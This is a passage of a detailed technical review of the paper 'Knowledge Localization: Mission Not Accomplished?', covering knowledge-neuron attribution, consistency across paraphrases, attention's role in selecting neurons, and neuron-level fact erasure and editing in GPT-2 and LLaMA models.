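# Query-dependent knowledge localization: the ICLR 2025 paper "Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?" and its editing method

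## Knowledge neurons and the assumption that a fact has a fixed place

Knowledge localization is the view that each fact is stored in a small, identifiable part of a language model. A model such as GPT-2 or LLaMA can complete "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin" without looking anything up, so the information must be somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If researchers knew which weights held a fact, they could correct or delete it without retraining the whole model. In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and a query is one fill-in-the-blank wording of that fact.

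*Knowledge Localization* (2024) tests this view. Its five authors, Yuheng Chen, Pengfei Cao, Yubo Chen, Kang Liu and Jun Zhao, work at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. They posted the paper in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it as a spotlight paper for 2025. They report that in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, different wordings of one fact often lead to different neurons. They conclude that the neurons depend on the query rather than the fact, and that attention, another part of the network, selects which neurons are used. They call this the query localization (QL) assumption and base an editing method on it.

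### The MLP as a memory

All of these models are transformers, stacks of layers that each have two parts. Attention moves information between the positions in a text. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, then processes each position on its own. MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out bias terms, an MLP computes

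$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position in the text, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The layer compares $x$ with each row of $K$, which acts as a key, and gets one number per key that is high when the match is good. These numbers are the neurons. Each neuron sets the weight of the corresponding row of $V$, and the weighted rows add up to the layer's output. In one of their examples, a key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the corresponding row of $V$ favors "while" as the next word.

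Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the fragments often shared just their last word, while in the upper layers they shared a topic or a type of statement.

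This does not show that a neuron holds a fact. The patterns were things like "ends with a time range" or "TV shows". A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every row of $V$. The keys also match features of wording, especially in the lower layers. Given this evidence, it would not be very surprising if a change of wording changed which neurons matter.

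### How Dai and colleagues find knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) moved from studying patterns to studying facts. They used BERT-base, an early Google model that fills in masked words. It has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so any given fact has 36,864 candidate neurons.

They start from a query with the object left blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Write $P_x(\hat{w})$ for that probability on query $x$ when the experimenter fixes one neuron at the value $\hat{w}$. If $\overline{w}_i^{(l)}$ is the value that neuron $i$ in layer $l$ normally takes on this query, its attribution score is

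$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \overline{w}_i^{(l)} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\,\overline{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

They raise the neuron gradually from zero to its normal value and add up how strongly the answer's probability responds along the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced this technique, called integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and explained why the gradient at the end point alone is not enough. Their example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient attributes none of the rise to $x$, even though $x$ caused it. Summing the gradients along the whole path from $x = 0$ includes the rise.

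When only one neuron's activation varies, the integral equals $P_x(\overline{w}) - P_x(0)$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This is the drop in the correct answer's probability when that neuron is set to zero. The score therefore measures the neuron's influence on one answer to one query.

A computer cannot take the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues measure the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points on the way up and average the results:

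$$\text{score} \approx \overline{w} \cdot \frac{P_x'(0.05\,\overline{w}) + P_x'(0.10\,\overline{w}) + \dots + P_x'(\overline{w})}{20}$$

Here $\overline{w}$ is again the neuron's normal value, and $P_x'$ is the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that neuron.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the true value, but they needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model.

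Dai and colleagues then apply a cut-off for each query, keeping every neuron whose score exceeds 0.2 times the highest score on that query. If the top neuron scores 0.10, they keep every neuron that scores above 0.02. Because the threshold is relative, they keep few neurons when one scores far above the rest and many when the scores are close together.

### The refining step

Dai and colleagues call the result a coarse set because they expected it to contain neurons related to grammar or word choice. To remove those neurons, they used several wordings of each fact, taken from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written templates. The templates for membership, for example, include "[X] is a member of [Y]", "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]". After filtering, they had 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates each, and 27,738 facts. They computed a coarse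 set for each wording of a fact and kept only the neurons that appeared in most of those sets.

Dai and colleagues reasoned that all wordings of a fact express the same knowledge, so the true knowledge neurons should appear for every wording, while neurons for syntax or vocabulary should vary with the phrasing. They explicitly presented this as a hypothesis, which Chen and colleagues later tested.

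The procedure could not have exposed the assumption as wrong. If a model answered "The capital of Ireland is ___" with one group of neurons and "Ireland's capital city is ___" with another, the refining step would discard both groups as noise and record whatever few neurons the two wordings shared as the fact's location. The number of neurons kept was also partly a choice. Dai and colleagues first required that a neuron appear in 70% of a fact's wordings, then raised or lowered that threshold in steps of 5 points for each relation until the average count fell between two and five.

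Chen and colleagues apply the attribution score and a threshold to each query separately and do not refine the resulting sets of neurons. Here, a knowledge neuron is a neuron that passes the threshold for one query. This approach shows where wordings disagree, but it also keeps any grammatical neurons that refining would have removed. A low overlap between two wordings could come from those grammatical neurons or from a difference in the neurons that express the fact, which is one reason the researchers also ran editing experiments.

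### What the method found in BERT

With those settings, Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, most of them in the topmost layers. The fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin) had two, in layers 9 and 10. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. So a fair part of each set seems to be tied to the relation ("capital of") rather than to the particular fact.

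They then changed the neurons' activations. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. For comparison, they did the same to neurons chosen only for their high activations. Zeroing those activations lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

These numbers were the main evidence for knowledge neurons, and they show that the method finds neurons that influence the answer. The drop is partly expected, since the score already selects neurons whose removal lowers the answer's probability. It is also under a third, and removing four neurons should lower the probability more than that if they were where the fact is stored.

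Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. Average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both subject and object, and close to zero on sentences with the subject alone or on random sentences. The two Dublin neurons responded most to sentences that called Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, and least to travel writing that mentioned both names without the relation. This pattern fits neurons that respond to the word "capital" about as well as it fits neurons that store the fact.

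*Darkness Visible* (2026), a replication, applies the method to 20 prompts at a single layer and finds largely the same top-ranked neurons whether the answer is "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it, and that integrated gradients measures influence rather than storage. The sample is small, and the top 20 neurons at one layer are a different set from the four or so that remain after refining. Facts with different relations also shared almost no neurons in BERT, so the same all-purpose neurons are unlikely to explain Dai and colleagues' results. The point about influence still holds, and it applies equally to Chen and colleagues, who use the same kind of score.

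### The assumption and two objections to it

Chen and colleagues use the term "knowledge localization (KL) assumption" for the idea that a fact can be traced to a few fixed knowledge neurons, whatever the wording. They treat it as the foundation of a line of work that includes the editing methods ROME and MEMIT, which alter a fact by changing MLP weights at chosen layers. In slides for the paper, Chen also questions the assumption on intuitive grounds, asking why knowledge that models learn in a distributed way from enormous amounts of text should end up concentrated in a handful of neurons.

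On storage, they object that the assumption is too rigid. They illustrate this with facts about the offices held by Suleiman I, a shah of Safavid Persia, and Christoph Ahlhaus, a German politician who was mayor of Hamburg. For each fact, they compare two wordings that differ by one verb, such as "Suleiman I, who has the position of" and "Suleiman I, who holds the position of". In heatmaps of the neurons, the dark spots are nearly the same for both wordings about Suleiman but move between the wordings about Ahlhaus. Chen and colleagues call facts of the first kind consistent and facts of the second kind inconsistent, and they argue that earlier research had in effect treated every fact as consistent.

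The heatmaps are only suggestive. They plot what the paper calls activation values, and selecting neurons by high activation performed poorly as a baseline in Dai and colleagues' experiments. The authors speculate that consistent facts are the ones a model has learned well, and the pair hints at this. Before any editing, the model in their case study correctly describes Suleiman as shah and gives his reign as 1666 to 1694, but it wrongly calls Ahlhaus the mayor of Bremerhaven. One pair can't confirm the explanation, and the authors leave the question to future work.

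The other objection is that the assumption ignores attention. An MLP processes one position at a time, so at the blank in "The capital of Ireland is ___", it can match a key for Irish capitals only if attention has already moved information from "Ireland" and "capital" to that position. An account that mentions only MLP neurons may describe where a fact is stored, but it leaves out how the model gets from a query to the right neurons. In the QL assumption, attention selects them. Two wordings of a fact have two sets of neurons, and when the model receives the first wording, its set becomes active while activation in the other set stays low.

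Work from 2026 offers evidence both for and against a fixed place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) extends query dependence from wording to task, and reports that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) finds sparse neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to a particular person or thing across aliases, misspellings and languages, with weaker and less consistent signs of them in the other models tested. The two findings are compatible, because a neuron that identifies Ireland under any spelling need not hold the name of its capital, and the wordings in ParaRel vary the phrasing of the relation but keep the subject's name the same.

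### Why the wording matters for erasure

Dai and colleagues had already proposed using knowledge neurons to remove unwanted information. They picked four relations that often involve sensitive personal data (place of birth, citizenship, occupation and place of work), found the 20 neurons that appeared most often for each, and set the corresponding rows of $V$ to zero. Erasing place of birth raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 106.6% on that relation and by 1.1% on the others.

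If the neurons tied to a fact depend on how the query is worded, a deletion like this may be incomplete. Someone could erase the neurons found with one wording, test that wording, find that the answer is gone, and release a model that still gives the answer when the question is phrased differently. This would defeat the purpose of deleting a home address or instructions for making a weapon.

Something similar happens with other ways of making models forget. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested models after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. They asked each question in up to 15 paraphrases, with and without unrelated questions in front, and counted a fact as forgotten only if no answer revealed it. Compared with asking once, this raised the measured share of facts still in the model by up to 43%. Part of that rise comes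 from asking more often, since the original model also gained 31%. Because these methods retrain the model instead of zeroing chosen neurons, the result cannot show where facts are stored. Singh and colleagues defend the strict standard by citing the right to be forgotten in European data protection law, which they read as requiring that nobody can recover the information.

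## Do different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons?

Different wordings of a fact mostly lead to different neurons. Chen and colleagues identified the knowledge neurons separately for each wording of 27,610 facts and measured how much the sets overlapped. On average, about 13% of a fact's neurons in GPT-2 appeared for more than one of its wordings, compared with about 5% in LLaMA3-8b. These numbers are low, but it is hard to say how high they would be if every fact had a fixed location, because the method also picks up neurons unrelated to the fact.

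### The facts and the overlap score

The facts come from ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. To test whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, they collected 328 templates for 38 relations. Every model they tested had poor consistency, though the results varied a lot between relations. Chen and colleagues dropped two relations that had no alternative wordings and kept the other 36.

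It would be odd for a model to use the same neurons for two wordings that it answers differently. The test also seems to include facts that a model gets wrong, since the only filter Chen and colleagues describe is the removal of those two relations, and one of their later analyses of LLaMA3-8b covers all 27,610 facts. For those facts, the attribution score measures a neuron's influence on an answer that the model would not have given.

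Some ParaRel relations also have several right answers, but each query lists only one. For example, Poland is the only listed answer for a country that borders Ukraine, and Australia is the only one for a country that has diplomatic relations with Brunei. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) measures consistency using only the relations with a single correct object. Chen and colleagues also keep the relations with several.

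For a fact with $k$ wordings, let $\mathcal{N}_i$ be the set of knowledge neurons for wording $i$. The strict consistency score (CS) is the number of neurons that appear in every set, divided by the number that appear in any of them:

$$CS_{\text{strict}} = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_1 \cap \mathcal{N}_2 \cap \dots \cap \mathcal{N}_k|}{|\mathcal{N}_1 \cup \mathcal{N}_2 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{N}_k|}$$

One bad measurement can bring this score down to zero, so Chen and colleagues relax it. In the version they use, a neuron counts as shared if it appears in at least two sets:

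$$CS = \frac{|\{\,n : n \text{ is in at least two of the sets}\,\}|}{|\mathcal{N}_1 \cup \mathcal{N}_2 \cup \dots \cup \mathcal{N}_k|}$$

Suppose three wordings of a fact give the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}, which contain six different neurons in total. Only a is in all three sets, so the strict score is 1/6. Both a and b are in at least two, so the relaxed score is 2/6. The relaxed score can never be lower than the strict one, which makes it harder for a fact to count as inconsistent.

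### The scores in three models

Chen and colleagues then split the facts into consistent ones ($K_C$) and inconsistent ones ($K_I$), once with a fixed threshold of 0.1 and once with Otsu's threshold, an image-processing technique that picks the cut that best separates a set of numbers into two groups. They repeated the test with three attribution methods. The table gives the share of facts that all three methods class as inconsistent, and the range of average scores across the methods.

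| Model | Threshold | Inconsistent under all three methods | Average CS of consistent facts | Average CS of inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 (fixed) | 42% | 0.21–0.25 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 | about 0.15 (Otsu) | 53% | 0.24–0.29 | 0.05–0.06 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 0.1 (fixed) | 55% | 0.20–0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA2-7b | about 0.17 (Otsu) | 70% | 0.25–0.30 | 0.06–0.07 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 0.1 (fixed) | 77% | 0.16–0.19 | 0.03 |
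| LLaMA3-8b | about 0.08 (Otsu) | 70% | 0.14–0.16 | 0.03 |

Even the column for consistent facts shows low average scores, between 0.14 and 0.30, so at least 70% of these facts' neurons appear for only one wording. The facts are consistent only relative to the rest. In their slides, Chen and colleagues give the example of a fact that scores 0.15, which counts as consistent at a threshold of 0.1 even though its neurons overlap very little.

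At the fixed threshold, the share of inconsistent facts rises from 55% in LLaMA2-7b to 77% in LLaMA3-8b. With Otsu's method it is 70% in both, because the method sets a separate threshold for each model, and the one for LLaMA3-8b is less than half the one for LLaMA2-7b. The average overlap across all facts is therefore a better way to compare models than Otsu's percentages. With Dai and colleagues' attribution method, weighting the consistent and inconsistent groups by size gives an average of about 0.13 for GPT-2, 0.11 for LLaMA2-7b and 0.05 for LLaMA3-8b. The drop may only mean that more neurons pass the selection threshold in LLaMA3-8b, which would enlarge the union and lower the score.

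Chen and colleagues also varied the threshold from 0.04 to 0.80 in steps of 0.02 and found inconsistent facts at every setting. Only the result at 0.04 adds much evidence, because any fact that scores below 0.04 also scores below every higher threshold.

### What the overlap test leaves out

Chen and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which checks whether two groups have different averages, to confirm the difference between consistent and inconsistent facts. The t-statistics are very large, from 105 to 236, but the groups differ in their scores because they were sorted by score. If someone divides a crowd into people above and below 170 cm, a t-test will find that the groups differ in height, but this is no evidence that there are two kinds of people. Otsu's method doesn't help either, because it will split scores into two groups even when their distribution has a single smooth peak.

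The agreement between attribution methods is more informative. In GPT-2, at the fixed threshold, the three methods classify 44%, 46% and 47% of facts as inconsistent, and 42% are inconsistent under all three. If the classifications were independent, that overlap would be below 10%. However, all three methods are variants of integrated gradients, so a weakness common to that family would affect them all. Chen and colleagues used Dai and colleagues' method, their own 2024 method, which starts from a dummy sentence of end-of-text markers, and Joseph Enguehard's method, which masks one word at a time. Enguehard designed his method to score words, so Chen and colleagues adapted it to neurons.

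The biggest omission is a ceiling, meaning the overlap one would see if the fact's neurons were the same every time and only the measurement varied. Without it, a defender of the knowledge localization assumption can say that the unshared neurons are false positives. Suppose a fact has a fixed core of four neurons, and each wording adds six unrelated neurons of its own. With two wordings, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. With eight wordings, which is close to ParaRel's average, it is 4/52, or about 0.08. The fact would then count as inconsistent at the fixed threshold even though its core neurons stay the same. Relaxing the score does not solve this, because the extra neurons still enlarge the denominator.

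This defense can explain a score of 0.03, the average for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, only if the method picks up about 16 extra neurons for each of the eight wordings. Four fifths of the neurons it finds for each wording would then be irrelevant to the fact. That would save the assumption but leave little reason to trust the method, which also provides the main evidence for knowledge neurons.

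In later work on a different problem, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied how models grade texts. They traced circuits, which are the attention heads, MLPs and connections that matter most for a task. They split their examples into two halves, traced a circuit on each, and used the overlap between the two as a ceiling for comparing different wordings. For Qwen2.5-7B, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, this ceiling was 65% to 70%. Circuits from the original and a reworded instruction overlapped by 74.9%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than a fresh sample of examples did. In Gemma-3-12B, the overlap after the same kind of rewording was about 54%, below the ceiling of 65% to 80%. Renaming labels such as "Premise" to "Statement A" lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points.

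Those circuits are averages over many examples, which reduces noise, so 74.9% isn't directly comparable with a consistency score of 0.03. A single fact would need a different ceiling, such as the overlap in neurons between two queries that differ only in punctuation.

### Neurons for grammar

The extra neurons could be ones that help the model handle a particular phrasing, rather than random errors. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a reason to take this possibility seriously in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the method found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of the words.

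So the procedure that locates neurons for Dublin also locates neurons for the plural. Niu and colleagues call the knowledge neuron thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and argue that MLPs store patterns for which words to produce, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. Their result means that the neurons compared in the overlap test probably include some for grammar, which Dai and colleagues' refining step was meant to remove.

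Niu and colleagues also offer a way to compare wordings without choosing a threshold. They take the attribution scores of all neurons for each of $n$ prompts, scale each list of scores to length 1, and stack the lists into a matrix. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of that matrix, their similarity measure is

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

The measure equals 1 when all the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are all at right angles to each other. A neuron that scores just under the cutoff for one wording and just over it for another barely changes the measure but can change the consistency score.

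High overlap is also ambiguous. *Darkness Visible* reports that eight neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small each rank among the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the paper's 20 prompts, which concern different facts. Neurons like these would appear for most wordings of any fact and raise that fact's consistency score without storing anything specific to it. To interpret the scores fully, one would also need to know the overlap between queries about unrelated facts.

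### Suppressing and enhancing the neurons

Counting neurons can't settle whether the unshared ones matter, so Chen and colleagues also changed them. For each query they took five sets of neurons, suppressed or enhanced the activations in each set, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

- **Self:** the query's own knowledge neurons.
- **Union:** all neurons found for the fact's other wordings.
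- **Intersection:** the neurons common to all the other wordings.
- **Refine:** the neurons that appear for more than one of the other wordings.
- **Unrelated:** random neurons, as many as in the query's own set.

Changing the query's own neurons had a large effect for both kinds of fact. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons from other wordings had a much smaller effect, and changing the intersection had an especially weak one. The drop was smaller for consistent facts. Chen and colleagues use the term "query-KN mapping" to mean that the neurons for inconsistent facts are tied to the query rather than the fact.

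Part of this result follows from the method, which selects a query's own neurons for their influence on the answer. The weak result for the intersection is also expected, because if even two wordings share few neurons, all of them together can share hardly any, and suppressing an empty set does nothing. Only the random set is the same size as the query's own set.

The most informative comparison is between suppressing the union and suppressing the query's own neurons. The union will usually be larger, so size can't explain why suppressing it has less effect. If a fixed core of neurons held the fact and contributed most to the answer, suppressing the union would suppress that core too, and should impair the answer about as much as suppressing the query's own neurons. For inconsistent facts, it impairs the answer less. This is good evidence against treating the unshared neurons as measurement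 noise, because they affect the answer to the query for which the method found them.

Grammar could still explain why different wordings lead to different neurons. A neuron that helps the model process "holds the position of" could affect the answer to every query with that phrase without storing anything about Christoph Ahlhaus. One could test this by keeping the phrase and changing the person. If the same neurons matter for Ahlhaus and for Suleiman, they probably process the phrase. If the neurons change with the person, the claim that a fact has different neurons for different wordings becomes much stronger.

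### Attention and "knowledge synapses"

The other half of the authors' proposal concerns attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head produces a matrix $A$ of attention scores. Entry $A^{(r,c)}$ is the weight that position $r$ in the text gives to position $c$, so the total of a column is the attention that one position receives from all the others and itself. Chen and colleagues call a column with a high total a knowledge synapse, a term they borrow loosely from neuroscience. Write $T_{l,h,c}$ for the total of column $c$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. For a model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and matrices with $C$ columns, the threshold and the set of synapses are then

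$$\tau = \frac{\alpha}{CLH} \sum_{l,h,c} T_{l,h,c}$$

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\,(c,l,h) : T_{l,h,c} > \tau\,\}$$

The sum divided by $CLH$ is the average column total, and the scaling factor $\alpha$ is 0.3 in all three models.

This threshold is lower than it looks. If $A$ holds the usual attention weights, each row adds up to 1. A query of $n$ tokens gives each head $n$ rows and $n$ columns, so the average column total is also 1, and $\tau$ is 0.3 for any query length. A position therefore counts as a knowledge synapse once it receives more than 30% of the average attention.

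The formula doesn't include the answer either, so it selects positions that receive attention for any reason, including reasons that have little to do with facts. *Darkness Visible* reports that the most important head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small sends 45.4% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text, so the formula would easily select that marker's column.

Chen and colleagues suppressed or enhanced the attention scores at the synapses. This substantially changed the activations of the query's own knowledge neurons, but had little effect on the neurons for other wordings or on randomly chosen neurons. It also changed the probability of the right answer, and the pattern was similar for consistent and inconsistent facts. In the heatmaps for Suleiman and Ahlhaus, the dark spots became lighter when the researchers suppressed the synapses. They use the term "dynamic KN selection"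 for the way attention selects the neurons that the model uses for a given query.

The experiment shows that a query's knowledge neurons depend on attention, but the architecture already makes that almost certain because attention supplies the information that the MLP works on. To show that the synapses are special, the researchers would have to suppress an equal number of other attention positions and find a smaller effect. They report a control only for the neurons, so the result may simply mean that reducing attention at well-attended positions disrupts how the model processes the query.

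The random neurons used as a control are not ideal either. The attribution score multiplies a neuron's normal activation by its average gradient, so it favors neurons that are already active. Random neurons are often close to inactive and may respond less for that reason alone. A fairer control would be neurons that are as active on the query as the selected neurons but have little influence on the answer.

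Enhancing the synapses changed the answer's probability much less than suppressing them did. Chen and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that attention already selects the right neurons, so more of it adds little. They take this as proof that attention selects knowledge and does not store it. That conclusion is too strong, because many working systems are easier to break than to improve, whatever the altered part does. A more direct test would move the attention pattern from one wording to another and check whether the active neurons switch as well.

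### The query localization assumption

Chen and colleagues combine the two findings into the query localization (QL) assumption. Write $\mathcal{N}(q)$ for the knowledge neurons of query $q$. The knowledge localization assumption requires

$$\mathcal{N}(q_1) = \mathcal{N}(q_2) = \dots = \mathcal{N}(q_k)$$

for all wordings of a fact, apart from measurement error. The QL assumption drops this requirement and adds that attention determines which neurons become active when a query comes in. A fact whose wordings all share the same neurons is then a special case, which is why the authors call the older assumption a simplification of theirs.

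The new QL assumption is safer partly because it claims less. Any attribution method that works on one query at a time will assign a set of neurons to each query, and the assumption is compatible with any amount of overlap between those sets. The union experiment gives fairly good support to the empirical claim that differences between the sets are real and common. The assumption's other empirical claim, about attention, has weaker support.

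Newer work on model errors suggests that dependence on wording is a matter of degree. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of MLP units that cause recurring mistakes in arithmetic word problems, so that switching them off corrects the model's answers. When they reworded the problems and switched off the same units, accuracy rose by an average of 15.0 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 46.2 points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For one type of problem in the Llama model, accuracy rose from 26% to 92%, so switching off the units worked almost as well as it had with the original wording. For one type in Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose only from 17% to 25%.

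When Liu and colleagues searched for units again using the reworded problems, for two types per model, accuracy reached 94% to 96%. These scores include the problems used for the search, which inflates the new units' accuracy. Two different groups of units can also fix the same mistake, so we can't tell from the scores how many units the old and new groups share.

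## Editing the neurons of one wording, of all wordings, or the consistent ones

If different wordings of a fact depend on different neurons, removing the neurons for one wording should leave the model able to answer the others. Chen and colleagues found roughly this in LLaMA3-8b. When they erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the model failed on only 4% of the fact's other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised this to 40% but doubled the model's perplexity. Their own method, which picks neurons that score well across wordings, reached 30% with much less damage. But it selects for neurons that the wordings share, so its success is weaker support for the query localization assumption than they suggest.

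### The edit rule and the scores

Write $W_{l,p}$ for the row of weights that neuron $p$ in layer $l$ adds to the layer's output. Chen and colleagues change it in one of two ways:

$$W_{l,p} \leftarrow \begin{cases} 0 & \text{(erasure)} \\ W_{l,p} - 2E(o) + 2E(o') & \text{(update)} \end{cases}$$

Here $E(o)$ is the embedding of the old answer, the vector that represents that word in the model, and $E(o')$ is the embedding of the new one. To change the model's answer about Christoph Ahlhaus from "mayor" to "general", the edit subtracts twice the vector for "mayor" from the row of every selected neuron and adds twice the vector for "general". When active, these neurons should then push the output toward "general".

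This update works best if a model uses the same word vectors for input and output. GPT-2 does, but the two LLaMA models use separate ones. Neurons in the LLaMA models can also have strongly negative activations, and for those neurons the update pushes the model toward the old answer. Both problems could help explain why many updates fail even on the edited query.

The researchers edit either the neurons for one query ($\mathcal{N}_i$) or the union of the neurons for all of the fact's wordings ($\mathcal{N}_u$). Reliability is the share of edited queries on which the edit works, and generalization is the same share for the fact's other wordings. Locality is the share of unrelated queries on which the model's answer stays the same. To check for wider damage, they also measure perplexity on five random entries from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and report the relative increase:

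$$\Delta \mathrm{PPL} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{before}}}$$

An update works if the model gives the new answer, while an erasure works if it no longer gives the right one. For erasure, Chen and colleagues therefore calculate reliability by subtracting the share of correct answers from 1. A reliability of 0.34 means the model still answers about two thirds of the edited queries correctly, even after losing all the neurons the method found for those queries.

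Taken literally, the erasure scores imply that the models answered nearly every query correctly before the erasure. GPT-2's generalization score of 0.09 on inconsistent facts would mean that it still answers 91% of the other wordings correctly afterward. That is hard to believe for a small model from 2019 on facts such as the birthplace of Lopo Soares de Albergaria. The researchers may have limited this experiment to facts that each model already answered correctly, or measured losses relative to its original answers, but they describe neither step.

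### Results for inconsistent facts

The table shows the results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b. CAS is the consistency-aware score that Chen and colleagues use in their method. The averages cover the three metrics before the perplexity column.

| Edit | Neurons edited | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | One wording ($\mathcal{N}_i$) | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.43 | +5% |
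| Erasure | All wordings ($\mathcal{N}_u$) | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 | +105% |
| Erasure | Chosen by CAS | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.51 | +9% |
| Update | One wording ($\mathcal{N}_i$) | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.41 | +8% |
| Update | All wordings ($\mathcal{N}_u$) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.43 | +93% |
| Update | Chosen by CAS | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.46 | +14% |

For consistent facts, editing one wording's neurons affects the other wordings much more than it does for inconsistent facts. In LLaMA3-8b, erasing $\mathcal{N}_i$ gives a generalization of 0.30, slightly above the reliability of 0.28. The contrast between consistent and inconsistent facts is similar in GPT-2 (0.47 against 0.09) and LLaMA2-7b (0.34 against 0.11), and it also appears when the neurons are updated instead of erased. So the consistency score predicts whether an edit will carry over to other wordings.

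With $\mathcal{N}_i$ erased, the model fails on 34% of the edited queries and 4% of the others. This is further evidence against a fixed core of neurons hidden among false positives, because erasing $\mathcal{N}_i$ would remove such a core and should impair all the wordings about equally. Neurons for grammar could still produce this difference.

The low reliability is a problem for both assumptions. Even for consistent facts, LLaMA3-8b answers 72% of the edited queries correctly after losing $\mathcal{N}_i$. Those neurons influence the answer, but the model can usually produce it without them, so it would be misleading to say that they store the answer, whether they belong to the fact or to the query.

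Erasing $\mathcal{N}_u$ in LLaMA3-8b is barely selective. The model changes its answer on half of the unrelated queries and fails on 36% to 40% of the queries about the fact. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of neurons in the union. They don't report how many there are or erase an equal number of random neurons for comparison, so some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage. The erasure is more selective in GPT-2, which fails on 60% to 65% of the queries about the fact and changes its answer on 30% of the unrelated ones, but its perplexity triples.

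### Choosing neurons that score well across wordings

CAS rewards a neuron for a high average score across wordings and penalizes it for variation. If a neuron scores $a_i$ on wording $i$ of a fact with $k$ wordings, then

$$\mathrm{CAS} = 0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a_i - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The method edits every neuron whose CAS exceeds 0.3 times the highest CAS for that fact.

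If a neuron scores 0.9 on all three wordings of a fact, its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is 0, so its CAS is 0.63. A neuron that scores 0.9 on one wording and 0 on the other two has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.42, so its CAS is about 0.08. If 0.63 is the highest score, the cutoff is 0.19, so the method keeps the first neuron and drops the second, while the union set would include both.

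It is not entirely clear what $a_i$ measures. Chen and colleagues describe it in their slides as an activation value, but they otherwise select knowledge neurons by attribution. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, high activation alone was a poor guide to a neuron's influence.

CAS is close to Dai and colleagues' refining step, which kept the neurons that appeared for most wordings of a fact. To see how close, consider a neuron that has the same score on a share $p$ of the wordings and zero on the rest. If the top neuron has that score on every wording, the other neuron passes the cutoff when

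$$0.7p - 0.3\sqrt{p(1-p)} > 0.21$$

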